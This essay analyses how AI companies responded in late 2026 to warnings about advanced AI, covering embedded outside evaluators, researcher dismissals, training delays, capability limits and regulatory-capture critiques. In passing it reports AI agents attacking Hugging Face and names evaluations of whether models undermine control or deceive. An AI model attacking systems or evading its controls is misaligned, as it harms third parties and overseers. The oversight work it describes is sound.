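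Coxon made no specific demand of the companies, so they were free to choose what to offer. He mainly appealed to other lab researchers, urging them to consider calling "for different conditions", according to another article in Fortune (2026).

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes their proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session.

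None of this was likely to become law soon. The House of Representatives had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

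On Saturday 12 September, at 10 a.m. in Washington, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An hour later xAI's Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but the direction was correct. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives these times.

The same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. He had given the interview on Friday, so Amodei's essay did not prompt the decision unless Altman knew about it in advance, but Coxon's post might have prompted it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since it had missed its target for user growth and investors were already nervous about AI shares.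 Staying private spares a company some shareholder pressure, but it doesn't by itself delay a model.

### What the four leaders promised

By "pacing", Amodei meant slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve, without stopping. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help to assess models during training as well as afterwards.
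2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The second step needed competitors to agree and, because the law may forbid some deals between them, the government to help. The third needed China's cooperation. Musk and Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's argument without committing their companies to anything an outsider could check.

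The essay also didn't say how much slower progress should be. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast", but thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners requested in 2023, because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

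President Trump objected that a slowdown would give China an advantage, but on 29 September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and the companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president had accepted Amodei's proposal to let outsiders examine the models, but not his proposal to slow their development.

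### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators within 33 days of the essay. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

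METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement on 5 November. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

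That concern is reasonable, since a full account of how a lab doubled its pace would be very useful to its rivals. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, which a company's own report might not do. Some people in the field responded to the assessment by calling for laws against letting AI build better AI, which also put new pressure on Anthropic.

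OpenAI took about twice as long and gave less access. On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

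These subjects are serious, but employees normally have much broader access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

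OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo can publish. Apollo can report something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules make it hard for OpenAI to suppress a damaging conclusion without anyone noticing, though they could discourage employees from mentioning problems to Apollo.

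Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. The accord had given OpenAI a weaker public promise to keep. However, OpenAI was not legally required to invite the four organisations in, and it might not have done so without the attention in September.

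### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, between making this promise and announcing the programme. On 9 October it said they had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, though he considered talking to METR his job.

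OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can share something improperly while trying to warn an evaluator about a real danger. To judge the accounts, outsiders would need to know what the three disclosed, what the rules were and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches on other subjects.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they made it riskier for other employees to talk to evaluators. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who read about Korbak in October and met an assessor in November would have had good reason to check the rules before saying anything. The restrictions on employee conversations therefore matter more than they would at a company where staff felt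 secure.

The case also shows a limit to staff power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board reversed a dismissal because almost the entire workforce threatened to leave. Three researchers are much easier to replace, and OpenAI stood by its decision despite the publicity and intense public interest in AI safety that autumn.

### Delayed training and new models

Anthropic did more than OpenAI to delay its own work. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not going well enough. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The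 count alone means little, because the issues could range from trivial to critical.

The delay was at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay looks smaller beside METR's finding. If AI has doubled a lab's pace, a lab that does nothing for six weeks of the year still makes as much progress that year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Amodei is also the only public source for the original November date, and companies often start large projects late for ordinary reasons.

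Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up the development of the next. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. He described the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic might extend.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He considers a case in which self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and it would take 26 generations to gain one year. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to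 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

Even these figures overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. But the rule could matter beyond the days it adds, because it gives Anthropic a set point to examine a new model before relying on it. Lengthening an existing wait is also easier than introducing one during an emergency.

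Meanwhile, companies kept releasing new models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to the companies' announcements. OpenAI's Astra, which was still forthcoming when the company paused training in August, was on the market by December. Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models also began in November, so Anthropic gave up future sales but did not withdraw any model that customers were already using.

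These releases don't prove that the companies broke their word, because pacing development never meant stopping it and they had trained some of these models before September. Finding out whether development had slowed would require comparing the rate of improvement with the companies' plans, about which they have published very little.

### Choosing a limit

The second step of Amodei's plan had barely begun by December. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported.

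Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every lab accepts. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the average probability the model gave to each correct next word

(The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes a root.) A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so labs could agree not to go below a certain figure until they had adequate safeguards.

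Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily manipulate it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab that had reached its perplexity limit could still use it to make its models more capable.

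OpenAI had also published figures on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Competitors usually guard such information, so the exchange was a step towards a shared standard. But after almost twelve weeks the two labs were still discussing what to measure and had not reached the harder question of where to set the limit.

### Other reasons for the promise

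The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer gave the labs a reason to slow down that was unrelated to Coxon. Amodei named it as one of his two main reasons for writing the essay, and he thought every leading company should behave as if the attack had been its own failure. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors.

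The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* adds two causes. Anthropic had just reported that people in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons. Concern had also been growing as more scientists issued warnings and more people saw for themselves what AI could do.

Several of the executives already held the views they expressed in September. By June, Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared politicians to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei's phrase "pacing the frontier" came from the July letter that Pachocki and Kaplan had signed. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone joined it. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause but launched xAI a few months later, so his agreement was a poor guide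 to what his company would do.

Amodei published his essay less than four days after Coxon's post. He could have written 3,800 words in that time, but he probably didn't come up with the whole plan in that time. Coxon's post more likely affected when he published and how many people paid attention.

The endorsements may also have been politically motivated. They came 52 days before the midterm elections, when legislators had discovered that voters might reward them for restricting AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not set. But the companies continued to act after the election on 3 November. Later that month, OpenAI let its assessors in, Anthropic announced its delay and Altman proposed capability limits, which suggests that getting through the election was not their only aim.

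However, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made new laws more likely, so the companies had as much reason to look responsible in late November as in September. The later steps are evidence against a short-term election tactic, but not against a longer effort to influence legislation. If a company kept delaying models after Congress had clearly abandoned the subject, that would be better evidence that it was acting on its beliefs.

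### Why the companies spoke on the same day

The executives' existing views can explain what they said, but not why all four said it within nine hours. Attention may have helped them coordinate. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes the companies as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down unless it knows that the other won't take advantage.

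The table uses invented numbers to show how public attention could change this. It gives the value to one company of each combination of choices, first without public pressure and then with a 3-point penalty for refusing to slow down, which represents lost trust, recruits and political goodwill.

| The company's choice | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 3 |
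| Race, without public pressure | 10 | 5 |
| Race, with public pressure | 7 | 2 |

Without public pressure, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 points instead of 8 if the rival slows down, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both slowed down. Public pressure takes 3 points away from a company that races, so slowing down becomes better whatever the rival does. If attention fades and the penalty drops to 1 point, racing becomes the better choice again.

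This fits the endorsements well. Once Amodei had published his essay and the whole industry was watching, disagreeing would have hurt Altman. It fits the companies' later conduct less well, because the public can see whether a company endorses a slowdown but not whether it slows down. A company can escape most of the pressure by endorsing the plan and continuing to race. The evaluators therefore matter more than the statements, and the limits on what they can see at OpenAI are a serious weakness.

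In this case, public attention probably hastened promises that some of the leaders were already inclined to make, and made it harder for the others to stay silent. OpenAI's promise of employee-like access is the change most likely to have been caused by public attention, because Altman made it within hours of Amodei's commitment. It is also the promise that OpenAI has most clearly weakened. Anthropic's six-week delay is a more substantial change, but it came more than two months after Coxon's post, and Amodei's own beliefs could explain it.

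### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected that the labs wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Late on 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election trick.

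By his own test, Anthropic has done reasonably well. It let evaluators in, delayed training and adopted a waiting period before any law required it to. OpenAI had paused training before the September promises and again that month, but its later steps mostly concerned assessment and proposals for an agreement. The test is imperfect, though, because a company that hoped for favourable rules might accept a six-week delay to get them. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which included only a narrow power to block dangerous models, gave some support to Sacks's suspicion.

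Other critics objected to who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that a few leading labs would set limits for everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow, with two consecutive profitable quarters and an upcoming stock market listing.

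Gomez has a commercial interest in avoiding strict rules, just as the leading companies have one in writing them, but his argument deserves an answer on its merits. Amodei's second step asks leading companies to coordinate on standards and limits, and a smaller competitor might have to accept the result without having taken part in the negotiations. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Companies would be unlikely to agree otherwise, but this would also keep the leader ahead of its competitors.

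How much a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on the type of rule. A limit on the ability of the most capable models restricts the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. A fixed cost favors the leaders. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for evaluators, security and legal advice, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of ability and by letting a public body set the limits. Amodei's November proposals, which would have the government or evaluators it licenses test models, would partly do this.

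The plan's defenders also have to answer Trump's objection about China. Amodei accepted part of it in September, writing that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He proposed holding safety talks with China while continuing to restrict exports to it. In his November essay, he praised the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small start on the third step of his plan.

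This answer makes the length of any slowdown depend on an uncertain estimate of China's progress. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and use six weeks of that lead for safety work. Their lead falls to seven and a half months, which leaves less time for later slowdowns unless they pull further ahead. If the Chinese labs are closer than they seem, even a short delay might use up most of the lead. American companies also benefit from describing the lead as short when they want to release a model, and few outsiders know enough to contradict them.
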